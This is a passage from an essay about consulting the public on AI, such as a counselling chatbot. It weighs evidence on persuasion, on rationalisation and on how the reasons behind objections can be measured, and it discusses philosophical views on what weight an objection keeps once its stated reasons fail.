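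The slides don't include the wording of the replies or the number of people who read them, and they mark the data as under review. The survey results on the same slides match those in the group's 2025 paper, so the survey was published, but it isn't clear that the experiment with the replies ever was.

The slides also don't show a control group that received no reply, so it is unclear how many people would have answered differently the second time anyway. Royzman and colleagues found that many supposed absolutists had misunderstood the question, and confused people are likely to give inconsistent answers. Some of the 9% may have read the question more carefully the second time. Random inconsistency would not easily explain why one reply was twice as effective as the safety reply, unless the samples were very small. If the figures hold up, just under a third of the people who said no benefit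 could sway them were open to a moral argument.

An appeal to values may add little when the belief is about facts. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, one version of the AI tailored its arguments to participants' values and another tailored its information. Both reduced belief in election fraud, with no significant difference between them.

People can also change a moral judgement without being persuaded by any argument. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people advice from a language model on everyday moral dilemmas. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. The researchers concluded that people deferred to the model whenever its advice seemed good enough.

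In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, removing the arguments cut the effect by about two thirds. People may have weaker opinions about an everyday dilemma than about a conspiracy theory they already believe, and so have less reason to demand an argument. If a participant drops a moral objection after hearing an expert, an organiser can't be sure that the argument convinced them, because they may have deferred to the expert.

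### What happens when the opinion is about AI?

Articles about algorithmic bias changed managers' opinions of AI in an experiment that predates ChatGPT. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, asked about 500 Americans with management experience whether a company should adopt an algorithm for hiring or lending. All participants were told that the algorithm treated men and women unequally. Some also read an opinion article arguing that AI can never be free of bias, which lowered their recommendations to adopt by 0.28 standard deviations. An article arguing that algorithms can be less biased than people raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations.

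In both cases, the existing human process was more unequal than the algorithm. Managers who saw this comparison recommended the algorithm more strongly, by 0.65 standard deviations, which was a larger effect than either article had. Yet the article about unavoidable bias still pushed managers towards rejecting AI, even though AI would have reduced the inequality in these cases. Some analyses also suggest that its readers were less interested in seeing the comparison.

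Concern about fairness may not have been the managers' only reason for rejecting AI. The same article made them expect more lawsuits and bad publicity, and Cowgill and colleagues found that managers with those fears were more likely to reject AI. A manager who feared a lawsuit could sincerely cite bias and remain opposed after learning that the algorithm was fairer, because a fairer algorithm can still lead to a lawsuit.

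Presentation also mattered. In a second study of about 500 people, some participants read a version of an expert's report that repeated its arguments in mathematical notation and was attributed to a physicist instead of a sociologist. This version had more influence in either direction, although it contained no new arguments.

No experiment seems to have corrected people's beliefs about AI's water use, energy use or accuracy and then measured whether they still objected to using AI. The nearest evidence concerns water use by data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Caltech reports that Amazon withdrew from a project in Tucson because of local concern about its cooling systems.

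In a March poll (*Data Centers*, 2026), the Rainey Center, an American policy organisation, told voters that data centres recycle water and asked whether this made them more or less supportive. Of those polled, 33% said more and 13% said less, a net gain of 20 points. A later wave found a net gain of 31 points, and the Rainey Center concluded that opposition "crumbles when voters get the facts". The March figures do not show that, because more than half of the voters reported no shift, and someone who goes from strongly opposed to mildly opposed can truthfully say they are more supportive. The question also encourages people to credit the fact they have just read, whereas asking for their overall view before and after reading it would not.

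Polls that ask people to assume a problem has been solved give mixed results. Third Way's *What's in It for Me?* reports that when a poll described data centres that use no water and do not raise other customers' electricity bills, 43% supported building them in their state and 41% were still opposed. Some of the remaining opponents may not have believed the assumption, and others may object to noise, pollution or AI itself. By contrast, Climate Power (2026), which campaigns for climate action, found that opponents led by 16 points when the data centres ran on fossil fuels, while supporters led by 25 points when they ran on clean energy. The source of the electricity therefore seems to be a real reason for many people's opinions.

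A stated worry can also reflect several others. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a Harvard poll in which people who expected a data centre to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than people who expected it to raise them. The gap shrank by about half after controlling for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. If the remaining gap is causal, correcting someone's belief about prices would change their opinion much less than the original gap suggests.

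The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* used a more suitable design, measuring the views of more than 3,200 adults before and after a randomised treatment. But it tested which investments by technology companies would win people's support. The results can show what people would accept in return for a data centre, but not whether answering their objections would satisfy them.

### Which verdicts move with their reasons?

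Answering a person's reason for an opinion can change the opinion only as much as it depended on that reason. Suppose a resident's opposition to the counselling chatbot is 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and her worry about privacy contributes 20 points. If the organisers' explanation halves that worry, her opposition should fall to 70. She would still object, so a poll that offered only "support" and "oppose" would show no change. If her desire for a human presence were enough to sustain her objection by itself, her opposition would stay at 80 even after the organisers had removed every doubt about privacy.

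This helps explain why the experiments differ. Belief in a conspiracy theory rests mostly on evidence, so answering the evidence weakens the belief. But the crime rate is probably a small part of why anyone supports a presidential candidate, and the number of immigrants is probably a small part of why many people want less immigration.

Evidence should therefore work best against objections to AI that are predictions, such as that a chatbot will give dangerous advice. Objections that depend on a comparison can also change if people see how well the alternative performs, as Cowgill's managers did. Correcting any single fact probably won't end a general dislike of AI. Facts are least useful against objections about what people owe one another, and the only sign that moral arguments work better is Inbar's incomplete data on food.

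By that measure, the counselling participant's second reason, that the chatbot would give bad advice, was the one most open to evidence. The clinicians' trial may well have weakened her opposition. The organisers could not have known this, because they heard only that she was still opposed.

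## How can one tell rationalisation from an objection with several reasons?

In a discussion, a person who is rationalising and a person with several sincere reasons can behave identically, each losing a reason, offering another and continuing to object. But a person with several reasons can usually name most of them before anyone argues with her, and her objection should weaken each time someone answers one, even if it never goes away. Researchers can check for both, although some people who are not rationalising will fail the checks.

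### True rejections

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a suspicion like Inzlicht's about the colleague in a 2008 blog post, *Is That Your True Rejection?* Strangers had dismissed his ideas about superintelligent AI, citing his lack of a PhD. He thought it more likely that the ideas had reminded them of science fiction or a doomsday cult, that they had rejected them at once, and that they had settled on the missing degree only when asked for a reason. The "true" reason, in Yudkowsky's sense, is whatever caused that initial rejection.

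He had two pieces of evidence. People did not mention his lack of a PhD when he wrote about human rationality, and he had never heard of critics of Eric Drexler, an early advocate of molecular nanotechnology, changing their minds after Drexler spent six years working out the technical details and earning a doctorate. The second is hearsay, but the first is a useful kind of check, because a reason that matters in one case should matter in similar ones. The check can still mislead if the cases differ. Some readers replied that people treat writing about rationality as advice they can try out for themselves, whereas a bold scientific forecast needs some sign that the forecaster has learned caution. Others pointed out that a person might have several objections, each decisive on its own.

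Yudkowsky's definition concerns how a rejection began, while an operative reason is one that sustains the verdict now. A man might have first recoiled from AI counsellors because of a film about killer robots, and since found reasons that would keep him opposed if he forgot the film. Philosophers face the same choice when they distinguish the reason a belief is based on from good reasons the believer merely has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) defines the former as the reason for which the person holds the belief. Bondy's *Epistemic basing relation* (2017) lists several rival accounts of what that means. On one, the reason must have caused the belief. On another, the person must be disposed to revise or give up the belief if she loses the reason, which is close to the definition of an operative reason. A further account depends on what she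 would say if asked to defend the belief, which is usually all that an organiser hears.

Readers of the post turned its question into a group exercise, the true rejection challenge. Each person names something they wish they did but don't, such as exercising more, and lists every reason for not doing it. The others then look for a way of doing it that none of these reasons rules out. If they find one and the person still won't try it, the list was incomplete or some of the reasons didn't matter.

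One critic of the exercise said that he might reject something for many reasons, with 25% of his objection resting on one, 22% on another, 20% on a third, and the rest on half a dozen small ones, so that no single reason was the true one. Another complaint was that an opponent can meet a condition as worded without giving a good reason to change one's view. For example, a sceptic might promise to believe in miracles if a reputable scientific journal reports that prayer has made someone's leg grow back, and an opponent might then produce such a report from 1880. A defender of the exercise agreed that the sceptic should keep his view in such a case. People find it hard to state in advance exactly what would convince them, and failing to do so does not show that they are insincere.

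### Several reasons, each of them enough

A simple model shows why an overdetermined objection looks so stubborn. Suppose the counselling participant objects as long as her unanswered reasons together outweigh the benefit she sees in the chatbot. She gives privacy a weight of 4, bad advice 3 and the need for a human being 5, and she puts the benefit at 2. The table also includes two other people, and all the numbers are invented. One of them is rationalising a dislike with a weight of 12, and his stated reasons have no weight of their own. The other shares the participant's practical worries but treats human presence as sacred, which the model represents with a weight of 100.

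| Reasons answered so far | Several reasons | Rationalising | Sacred value with practical worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 107 |
| Privacy | 8 | 12 | 103 |
| Privacy and bad advice | 5 | 12 | 100 |

Every number in the table is greater than 2, so all three people object at every stage. The organisers would hear the same answer from each of them, even though the first person's objection has lost more than half its strength.

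Her objection is overdetermined because each of her weights alone is greater than the benefit of 2. If her estimate of the benefit rose to 6, perhaps after she heard how long callers wait at night, no single reason would be enough. She would then stop objecting after the second answer, because the remaining weight of 5 is less than 6. So the same reasons can make an objection overdetermined when the benefit is small and fragile when it is large.

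### How much a new reason tells an observer

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 people object to the chatbot, of whom 100 are rationalising and 100 have several sincere reasons. After the organisers answer everyone's first reason, 90 of those who are rationalising and 80 of the others give a new one. Of the 170 people who give a new reason, 90, or 53%, are rationalising. The organisers would have guessed 50% before anyone spoke, so a new reason is almost no evidence that someone is rationalising.

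A second new reason, with the same proportions, would raise the figure only to 56%. A very long series of new reasons would be better evidence, because a person with three sincere reasons runs out after three, but few discussions last that long.

Now suppose that everyone had written down all their reasons before the discussion. Among the people who gave a new reason, 60% of the sincere ones had it on their list, compared with 20% of those who were rationalising. That is 48 sincere people and 18 who were rationalising, so the chance that any one of them is rationalising falls to 27%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer by multiplying the starting odds by how much likelier each observation is if the person is rationalising:

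1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.8) × (0.2 ÷ 0.6) = 0.375

Odds of 0.375 to 1 are a probability of about 27%. Of the 104 people whose new reason was not on their list, 72 (69%) are rationalising.

Using the second figure would be unfair to anyone who thought of the new reason during the conversation. Suppose the meeting also includes 100 people who learn as they talk, and 80 of them give an unlisted reason. That brings the number of people with an unlisted reason to 184, of whom only 39% are rationalising. An organiser who considers only two explanations will count those 80 people as probable rationalisers.

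### Listing reasons before anyone answers them

The list separates reasons a person already had from reasons she produced under pressure. It should come after the verdict because, as Haidt warned, searching for reasons can change an attitude. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports such an effect on judgements of moral dilemmas.

The 20% in the example may be too low for objections to AI. Someone who reads a lot of criticism of AI could list ten reasons without depending on any of them. People can also rationalise days before the meeting and list those reasons when they arrive. So the list shows that a person had a reason earlier, but not that her verdict depended on it.

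A close fit between the reason and the verdict does not help tell the two apart either. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) reports survey experiments in which changing one attitude did not necessarily change related ones, even among people whose opinions normally went together. The participant might sincerely believe that chatbots leak data and sincerely oppose this one, without the belief contributing much to the opposition.

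A list also leaves out reasons that people cannot put into words or would rather not admit. Yudkowsky thought that disagreements which outlast a first conversation usually come from such reasons, including intuitions that are hard to verbalise, professional habits, and fear of having been wrong. He suggested asking openly about the respectable ones, such as professional habits, and leaving people to examine the embarrassing ones for themselves, because trying to psychoanalyse an opponent in public tends to ruin the conversation. A nurse on the panel might well agree that years of night shifts had shaped her view, but she is unlikely to agree that she fears for her job.

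### Asking what would change the verdict

Pollsters often ask whether a fact makes people more or less supportive of something, as the Rainey Center did with data centres that recycle water. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that people often answer such questions by reporting how much they support the thing, instead of how much their support has changed. In a 2017 poll of 575 Alabama voters, 29% said allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a US Senate candidate, made them more likely to support him. Many of them probably meant they supported him anyway. Similarly, an objector who says a privacy guarantee has made no difference may only mean that she still objects.

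Graham and Coppock recommend asking for the opinion itself in two situations, for instance how strongly a person opposes the chatbot now and how strongly she would oppose it if she knew nothing about the guarantee. They checked both kinds of question against randomised experiments that measured the information's real effect. According to *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)*, the usual question got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of 20 comparisons, and their alternative got it wrong in 3.

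When a participant has several reasons that are each enough to make her object, asking whether fixing one problem would change her mind reveals little, because her other reasons would remain. Two other questions are more useful. The first is whether she would object if privacy were the only thing wrong with the chatbot, and the same for each of her other reasons. If she says yes every time, she regards each reason as sufficient. The second is whether she would object if nothing on her list were wrong with it. She should say no if those reasons are why she objects, but if she is rationalising, she should go on objecting or start looking for another reason.

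People's answers to such questions are still guesses. In the spring of 2024, about a tenth of Donald Trump's supporters said they would vote for him if a New York jury acquitted him but not if it convicted him. The jury convicted him, with no detectable effect on how many of them stayed with him. They had been less reliable supporters than the others for months, so their answers seem to have expressed lukewarm support more than a real condition. An objector who says better privacy would win her over may likewise be expressing only a weak objection.

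Someone who cannot imagine a chatbot that never leaks may also say she would object to one anyway, because she is thinking of the chatbot she expects to get.

### Measuring how strongly people object

The verdicts in the table never change but the strengths do, so researchers should measure strength before and after each answer. The scale must go high enough to distinguish between strong objections. On a seven-point scale, strengths of 12 and 8 would both be recorded as 7, and the answer about privacy would seem to have had no effect.

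Small changes are hard to interpret because people's moral judgements also change when nobody has answered their objections. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants judged the same dilemmas three times. Changes between the first two occasions generally did not last, and people who had changed a judgement once were more likely to change again. Only a small proportion of the changes came from people who said they had thought more about a dilemma or discussed it with someone. A fall of one or two points after an answer could therefore be chance. A control group that hears no answer allows for this on average, but an organiser watching one participant has no such comparison.

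An objection that stays equally strong does not prove that someone is rationalising, either. In the table, the objection of the person with a sacred value falls from 107 to 100, a change no questionnaire would reliably detect. Distrust can also keep an objection steady. If the participant does not believe the service will delete the conversations, privacy keeps its full weight of 4, and her objection stays at 12 after the organisers' explanation.

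A person who thinks of a new reason during the discussion would show a different pattern. If she began with only privacy and bad advice, her objection would start at 7, then fall to 3 and then to 0 as the organisers answered her. It would rise to 5 when it occurred to her that a person in distress deserves a human being. Measurements taken only at the beginning and the end would show a fall from 7 to 5 and miss the drop to 0. Even the full pattern would be ambiguous, because someone who was rationalising might also waver before finding a new argument.

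### Varying the facts at random

Researchers can also infer people's reasons from a series of judgements instead of asking for them. Each participant reads short descriptions, known as vignettes, of many counselling services. The services vary at random in whether they delete their records, how good their advice is, and whether a human counsellor listens in. If a participant objects more strongly whenever a service keeps records, privacy matters to her, whether or not she mentions it.

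*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to test how well people know their own reasons. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine features that varied from one choice to the next. The researchers calculated the weight each person gave each feature and compared it with the weight the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all the same choices, which suggests that they were not just inferring their reasons from what they had picked.

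These results are much more encouraging than Nisbett and Wilson's, or than the reversed survey answers in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. But the participants could see every relevant feature, and choosing a holiday home is not a moral question. The film choices, which had a small real consequence because participants later watched a trailer, gave the weakest of the three results.

The study also casts some doubt on the threshold model. Adding up weighted features best described only 40% of the participants. The rest used shortcuts, such as deciding on one feature and ignoring the others. If the counselling participant decides on human presence alone, answers about privacy and advice will not weaken her objection. She would look like the rationalising person in the table, although she has a good operative reason.

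Vignettes need ratings of how strongly participants object, because yes-or-no verdicts can hide an overdetermined objection here too. Suppose a service can have any combination of three faults, which gives eight versions. If a participant gives the faults weights of 4, 3 and 5 and the benefit a weight of 2, any single fault outweighs the benefit, so she would reject every version except the one with no faults. Fixing the privacy fault would then change her verdict in only one of four comparisons, the one where nothing else was wrong. The same is true of the other two faults, so an analyst would conclude that all three matter equally and not very much. Ratings of how strongly she objects would let the analyst recover her weights.

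The method can also include Yudkowsky's comparison. If some vignettes describe a telephone line with human counsellors who record their calls, a person who worries about records should object to those too, at least somewhat. If she objects only when a machine keeps the records, then either the machine itself bothers her or she thinks machines leak more, and another vignette could specify the risk of a leak. However, the researchers have to choose the features in advance, so they will miss any reason they did not think of, including one that the participant would have thought of only in conversation. They also have to ask her to take each description as true, and a person who distrusts the health service may not.

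### Asking supporters the same questions

These results mean little without a comparison, because supporters may hold on to their verdicts in the same way. *Taking Another Look at Counterarguments* (Marshall, 2018) collects 287 questions from American polls between 1973 and 2018 in which pollsters took a person's answer, presented a counterargument, and asked whether the person would keep the answer. On average, 38% of people gave up their answer, although some of them only moved to "don't know" or refused to answer again. People with strong opinions gave up their answers less often.

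One of the polls asked whether private health plans should have to cover maternity care. When supporters heard that some people would pay for benefits they do not use, 28% abandoned their position. When opponents heard that maternity cover would become unaffordable for some women who need it without the rule, 43% abandoned theirs. Across all the polls, though, supporters of a proposal were about five percentage points more likely than opponents to abandon their position, after Marshall adjusted for other differences.

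Marshall also found that each counterargument a person had already heard raised the rate of switching by about four points. The threshold model would predict this if each counterargument removed some of the weight behind an answer, so that a few more people fell below their threshold. But people may also switch because they are tired of the questions or want to be agreeable, and the polls cannot separate these explanations.

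Researchers could ask a supporter of the counselling chatbot for her reasons, rebut one and see how she responds. She might say that the chatbot will shorten waiting times, learn that it won't, and then say that it will save money. If supporters do this as often as objectors, a change of reason is no evidence against objectors in particular. Equal rates would not show that either group was sincere, since both could be rationalising. Both groups would also need to hear rebuttals of similar quality. Otherwise, supporters might seem more stubborn than objectors only because they heard weaker rebuttals. The maternity poll could not guarantee similar quality, because its two sides heard different arguments.

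## Does an objection still count when its stated reasons fail?

An objection can still count after all its stated reasons have failed. It may be evidence that something is wrong, even though it no longer works as an argument. The person who makes it may also be entitled to a say even if she cannot defend it. Philosophers disagree about how much weight the objection deserves on either ground, and the answer depends partly on the purpose of consulting the public.

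### Why ask the public at all?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that nobody knows for certain what values AI systems should have. This is why a health service may need residents to tell it how a counselling chatbot ought to behave. Reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter, how much they matter, and whether moral questions have a single right answer at all. A developer therefore cannot justify a disputed rule by showing that it is correct, a problem Steingrüber and Baum call a justificatory gap. Democratic approaches try to fill this gap with the political justification that the people a rule affects had a say in it.

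One defence of this approach is that public input leads to better rules. People may know what is good for them better than experts do, and a large group may judge more reliably than its members. The second claim usually relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority voting. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. The theorem assumes independence, which is lost when people all rely on the same newspaper. It also assumes that there is a right answer, which fits badly with the doubts that led people to seek a democratic justification. If the health service asked for this reason, the counselling participant's objection counts because it might be correct, and evidence that her judgement is unreliable should reduce its weight.

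Another defence of public input is that it stops some people from coercing others. Steingrüber and Baum argue that supporters of this defence must show that an AI system's rules can coerce people, that the coercion would otherwise be unjustified, that a democratic process can justify it, and that experts acting alone cannot.

None of these is easy to show. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce a user who can easily buy it elsewhere, though it might if everyone had to shop through that assistant. Experts might justify their choices with a method for acting under moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral theory by how likely it is to be true. A democratic process also depends on moral assumptions, such as that all votes should count equally, which some of the people affected might reasonably reject. And the principles that everyone can accept may be too few to govern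 an AI system. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and suggest combining the two, with safeguards to keep any one AI system from becoming unavoidable.

Their point about alternatives concerns the rules inside an AI system, but it also applies to the decision to use one. If the chatbot replaces the only counsellors on duty at night, a caller who wants to talk to a person has no other option. The participant's objection would then matter partly because the decision binds people like her, as it still does after the organisers have shown that the transcripts are safe.

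### Reasons that other people could accept

Some philosophers would still ask her for a particular kind of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* defines public reason as the requirement that shared rules be justifiable to everyone who has to live under them. John Rawls applied it to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice. He thought citizens and officials should be able to defend their positions on these with reasons that others could reasonably accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. He allowed religious citizens to argue in religious terms in public debate, but expected someone to translate their arguments into secular terms before a parliament or court acted on them.

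Public reason is attractive mainly because it treats people as equals. Suppose a resident wants to ban the chatbot because her scripture forbids it. If she succeeded, a caller of another faith, or none, would lose a service for a reason he has no cause to accept, and the ban would look to him like plain force.

All three of the counselling participant's reasons would probably pass this test. Anybody could share her worry about privacy, and it failed only because the organisers had an answer to it. Her claim that a person in distress deserves a human being needs no religious premise, and people who disagree with it can still understand and weigh it. So public reason rules out sectarian reasons but allows some reasons that nobody can prove.

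Applied as a strict filter, Rawls's standard rewards people for having presentable reasons, so it would encourage them to shift their justifications. Organisers might then treat the shifts as a sign of bad faith. Rawls did not design the standard for a residents' panel, and an organiser who applies it there should expect this side effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* distinguishes consensus theorists, who want shared or accessible reasons, from convergence theorists such as Gerald Gaus, who allow people to support the same rule for different reasons. Two residents might support a rule that a human must always be on call, one because of her faith and the other because he fears lawsuits. Gaus also thought that a person's own reasons could defeat a rule. If a rule is worse than no rule from her point of view, it isn't justified to her, even if nobody else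 shares her reasons.

Gaus counted only the reasons a person would have after a respectable amount of sound thinking. An objection that rested only on a mistake about privacy would therefore drop out, while one based on a considered belief about human presence would remain. Even so, his view comes close to giving each reasonable person a veto. Among thousands of residents, somebody will have a reasonable objection to almost any rule, including a rule that bans the chatbot. The outcome then depends on what happens when no rule passes. A veto helps the chatbot's supporters if the health service may use it unless a rule forbids it, but helps the objectors if the service needs permission first.

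### When the verdict itself is evidence

The bioethicist Leon Kass thought that a verdict could deserve respect without a complete argument behind it. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998) calls for a ban on human cloning. Kass concedes that revulsion is "not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he asks whether anyone can fully explain the horror of murder, rape, cannibalism or father-daughter incest, and he holds that failing to explain it would not make the horror suspect. He concludes that widespread revulsion is prima facie evidence of a violation, meaning evidence that stands until rebutted, and that those who would dismiss it bear the burden of argument.

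This is partly right. Most people are more certain that murder is wrong than they are of any theory about why, so refuting one theory gives them no reason to doubt that murder is wrong. Much of Kass's essay also gives reasons against cloning besides revulsion, for example that it would be an experiment on a child who could not consent and would turn having children into a kind of manufacture.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replied that Kass's examples do not support him. Murder and rape harm people who have not consented, a child cannot consent to incest, and sex with animals usually makes them suffer. People can state why these acts are wrong, so the examples do not show that disgust detects wrongs that argument cannot explain. In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies* (Nussbaum, 2004), she also points out that people have felt disgust at Jews, at mixed-race couples and at disabled people in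 public places. Kass must either say that this disgust was wise or admit that he needs a way to tell good disgust from bad, and he offers none. Disgust also misses real wrongs such as racism and greed, which have often been too popular to provoke it.

Nussbaum defends some emotions, including indignation, which responds to a wrongful harm and rests on reasons that people can share. Disgust responds instead to the idea of contamination. She draws on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, who later worked on the surveys of genetically modified food. People will accept a poisonous mushroom once it is free of poison, but they refuse to eat even a sterilised cockroach. If some objections to AI resemble the reaction to the cockroach, no assurance about safety will end them, and their persistence will not be a sign of wisdom.

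The counselling participant's objection is probably not of this kind. She thinks vulnerable people would receive less than others owe them, which sounds more like indignation than disgust. Nussbaum's criticism applies better to someone who finds AI companions unnatural and can say no more than that. May (2016) argues in *Repugnance as Performance Error* that the deeper problem with appeals to repugnance is that repugnance is irrelevant to the psychology of moral judgement. If he is right, neither Kass's praise of disgust nor Nussbaum's attack on it tells us much about most moral objections.

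Ethical intuitionists hold a more modest view, which does not depend on disgust. They think that when a moral claim seems true on reflection, this gives it some support (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intuitionism in Ethics*). Some AI ethicists have proposed that researchers collect moral intuitions from many people, filter out those that reflect bias, and align AI systems with the small set that remains. This gives the public a role without treating every reaction as wisdom. But researchers would need a standard for telling reliable intuitions from unreliable ones, which Nussbaum found missing in Kass, and whoever sets that standard will decide many of the results.

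If intuitions carry some weight, accusing someone of rationalisation makes their objection harder to dismiss. Suppose the participant had an intuition against the chatbot and produced the privacy worry only to defend it. Her verdict never depended on the worry, so refuting it leaves the verdict with as much support as before. The critic still has to show that the intuition is unreliable.

### Verdicts with a discreditable origin

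Debunking arguments explain where a belief came from to try to show that the person holding it is not justified. According to Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), they argue that the process that led to the belief does not track the truth, meaning that it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. For example, someone who remembers choosing a belief by tossing a coin should give it up. Similarly, a mother who realises that she would admire her son whatever he did should give up her belief that he is admirable.

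Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, describes how one might detect that a person is rationalising without examining her arguments. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), he imagines a friend called Alice who praises some of the men she dates for their wit and rejects others as self-absorbed. After scores of dates, she has liked every man of at least six foot four and nobody shorter. Height predicts her verdicts but has no plausible connection with wit, so her reasons are probably rationalisations. Greene thinks that much of deontological philosophy is also "a kind of moral confabulation", in which people justify their emotional reactions by appealing to rights and duties.

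His evidence includes responses to the trolley problem. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Brain scans by Greene and colleagues showed more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered acts like the push. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, accepted these results as preliminary and offered an evolutionary explanation. He argued that only the push triggers an inherited response, because our ancestors encountered violence at close quarters but had no railway switches. Singer thought it morally irrelevant how long a method of killing has existed, and concluded that we should trust such intuitions less. One could apply the same argument to the participant. If she objects to the chatbot only because humans evolved to seek comfort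 from human faces and voices, perhaps her objection reflects that evolutionary history rather than what callers deserve.

According to Kahane, the argument works only if the suspect process leaves no room for anything that does track the truth. Suppose one member of the panel is a night counsellor who fears for her job. Her fear may have prompted her to look closely at the chatbot and find good reasons against it, and those reasons may now sustain her verdict. Kahane calls this post hoc justification and distinguishes it from rationalisation, in which the suspect motive also shapes the reasons. Even a successful debunking would show only that her belief is unjustified, not that the chatbot is acceptable.

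Evolutionary debunking is also hard to confine to the intuitions it is meant to discredit. Singer expected the objection that rejecting intuitions leads to scepticism about all of morality, and replied that some judgements, such as that five deaths are worse than one, seem to come from reason instead of evolution. Kahane answers with the example of a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his garden, until someone tells him that his garden is not special and he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no better. Likewise, if evolution discredits our concern for the people close to us, extending that concern to everyone does not justify it. In *Evolution and impartiality* (Kahane, 2014), he adds that this kind of argument would force us to give up the conviction that suffering is bad.

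The case for the chatbot rests on the belief that distress is bad. A supporter who says the chatbot will relieve distress at three in the morning assumes this, and evolution can explain the belief at least as easily as it explains a preference for human company. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad apply debunking to the design of AI systems and doubt that aligning AI with human preferences would be safe. Their doubt covers everyone's preferences, so an organiser cannot use it against objectors alone.

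Kahane's reply also has a limit. He notes that debunking arguments presuppose moral facts independent of our attitudes, since otherwise there would be no independent truth that our evolved beliefs could fail to match. He also accepts that ordinary bias, such as self-interest or vanity, can discredit a particular belief. Organisers may therefore discount a verdict if they have good evidence that a specific irrelevant influence produced it. They would need something like Alice's dating record, and a resident changing her reason twice in a single meeting is far weaker evidence.

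### Reasons that people have no words for

A person may also fail to explain an objection because her society does not yet have words for it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker described this problem in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). One of her examples is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's repeated sexual advances. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she did not know how to describe what had happened and said she had left for personal reasons. The authorities rejected her claim. She later met other women with similar stories, and the group settled on the term "sexual harassment".

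Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice. It happens when people cannot understand an important part of their experience, or explain it to others, because people like them have had too little say in shaping the concepts that everyone uses. An official who judged Wood's case by her stated reason would have got it badly wrong. The counselling participant may be in a similar position. Officials and engineers have supplied most of the vocabulary for discussing chatbots, including "privacy", "accuracy" and "safety", and she may have started with those words because they were on the agenda.

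Not everyone who struggles to put an objection into words is suffering an injustice in Fricker's sense. Inzlicht's colleague, for example, works at a university and has more access than most people to the places where public concepts form. The families in Allegheny County had a different problem. They could explain their objection well, but the official record left it out.

Anyone can use Fricker's idea to protect a prejudice. A man who dislikes his new neighbours can also say that he has a reason he cannot express. Wood's case suggests a partial test, which is whether other people can investigate the complaint once someone finds the words for it. The new term picked out particular acts and harms, so people who had never experienced them could investigate. Other women also recognised the experience, but that is weaker evidence, because people who share a prejudice recognise one another's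 descriptions of it too. The participant's third reason partly meets this test. Researchers can study whether callers feel abandoned when they learn that nobody is listening, though the answer would not settle everything she means by "deserves".

### A vote needs no explanation

Voters don't have to give reasons for their choice. Someone who supports a candidate because of a refuted rumour has the same vote as someone who has read every manifesto. If the panel worked the same way, a member's objection would count in full even if her reasons failed, because her right to a say comes from being affected by the decision.

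John Stuart Mill distrusted this kind of freedom. He opposed the secret ballot because a vote gives power over other people, and he thought voters should answer for how they use it. Brennan and Pettit (1990), in *Unveiling the Vote*, revive the argument. They think open voting would encourage people to vote in ways they could defend in discussion, and that many modern societies could prevent bribery and intimidation without secrecy. Lever (2007), in *Mill and the Secret Ballot*, disagrees, arguing that privacy is central to democratic citizenship and that secrecy is therefore more than a practical protection against bribes and threats.

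The case for open voting is somewhat weaker if people are good at defending their choices with reasons they did not rely on. Voters who had to explain themselves might choose better, or they might choose as before and prepare a respectable explanation. Mill's point about power is still sound, because whichever way a panel votes on the chatbot, it takes something from either the callers who would have used it or those who wanted a person. Panel members therefore have a duty to have reasons for their votes, even if they have a right to keep them private. An equal vote also does not make a verdict good evidence, so the organisers can count the participant's vote in full and still conclude that her views on encryption are worthless as advice.

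### Supporters rationalise too

Unlike elections, consultations often apply different rules to supporters and objectors. In the counselling case, the organisers examined each of the participant's reasons but did not ask the residents who liked the idea for theirs. Some of those residents may have been rationalising too, and surveys have found supporters who would allow a technology whatever its consequences.

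Checking only one side's reasons can decide the outcome. Suppose a town has 100 supporters and 100 objectors, and 30 people on each side give a reason that would fail if checked. If the organisers check only the objectors and discount those whose reasons fail, they will count 100 supporters against 70 objectors, and an even split will look like a 59% majority. They will find a tie if they check both sides, with 70 people left on each, or if they discount nobody.

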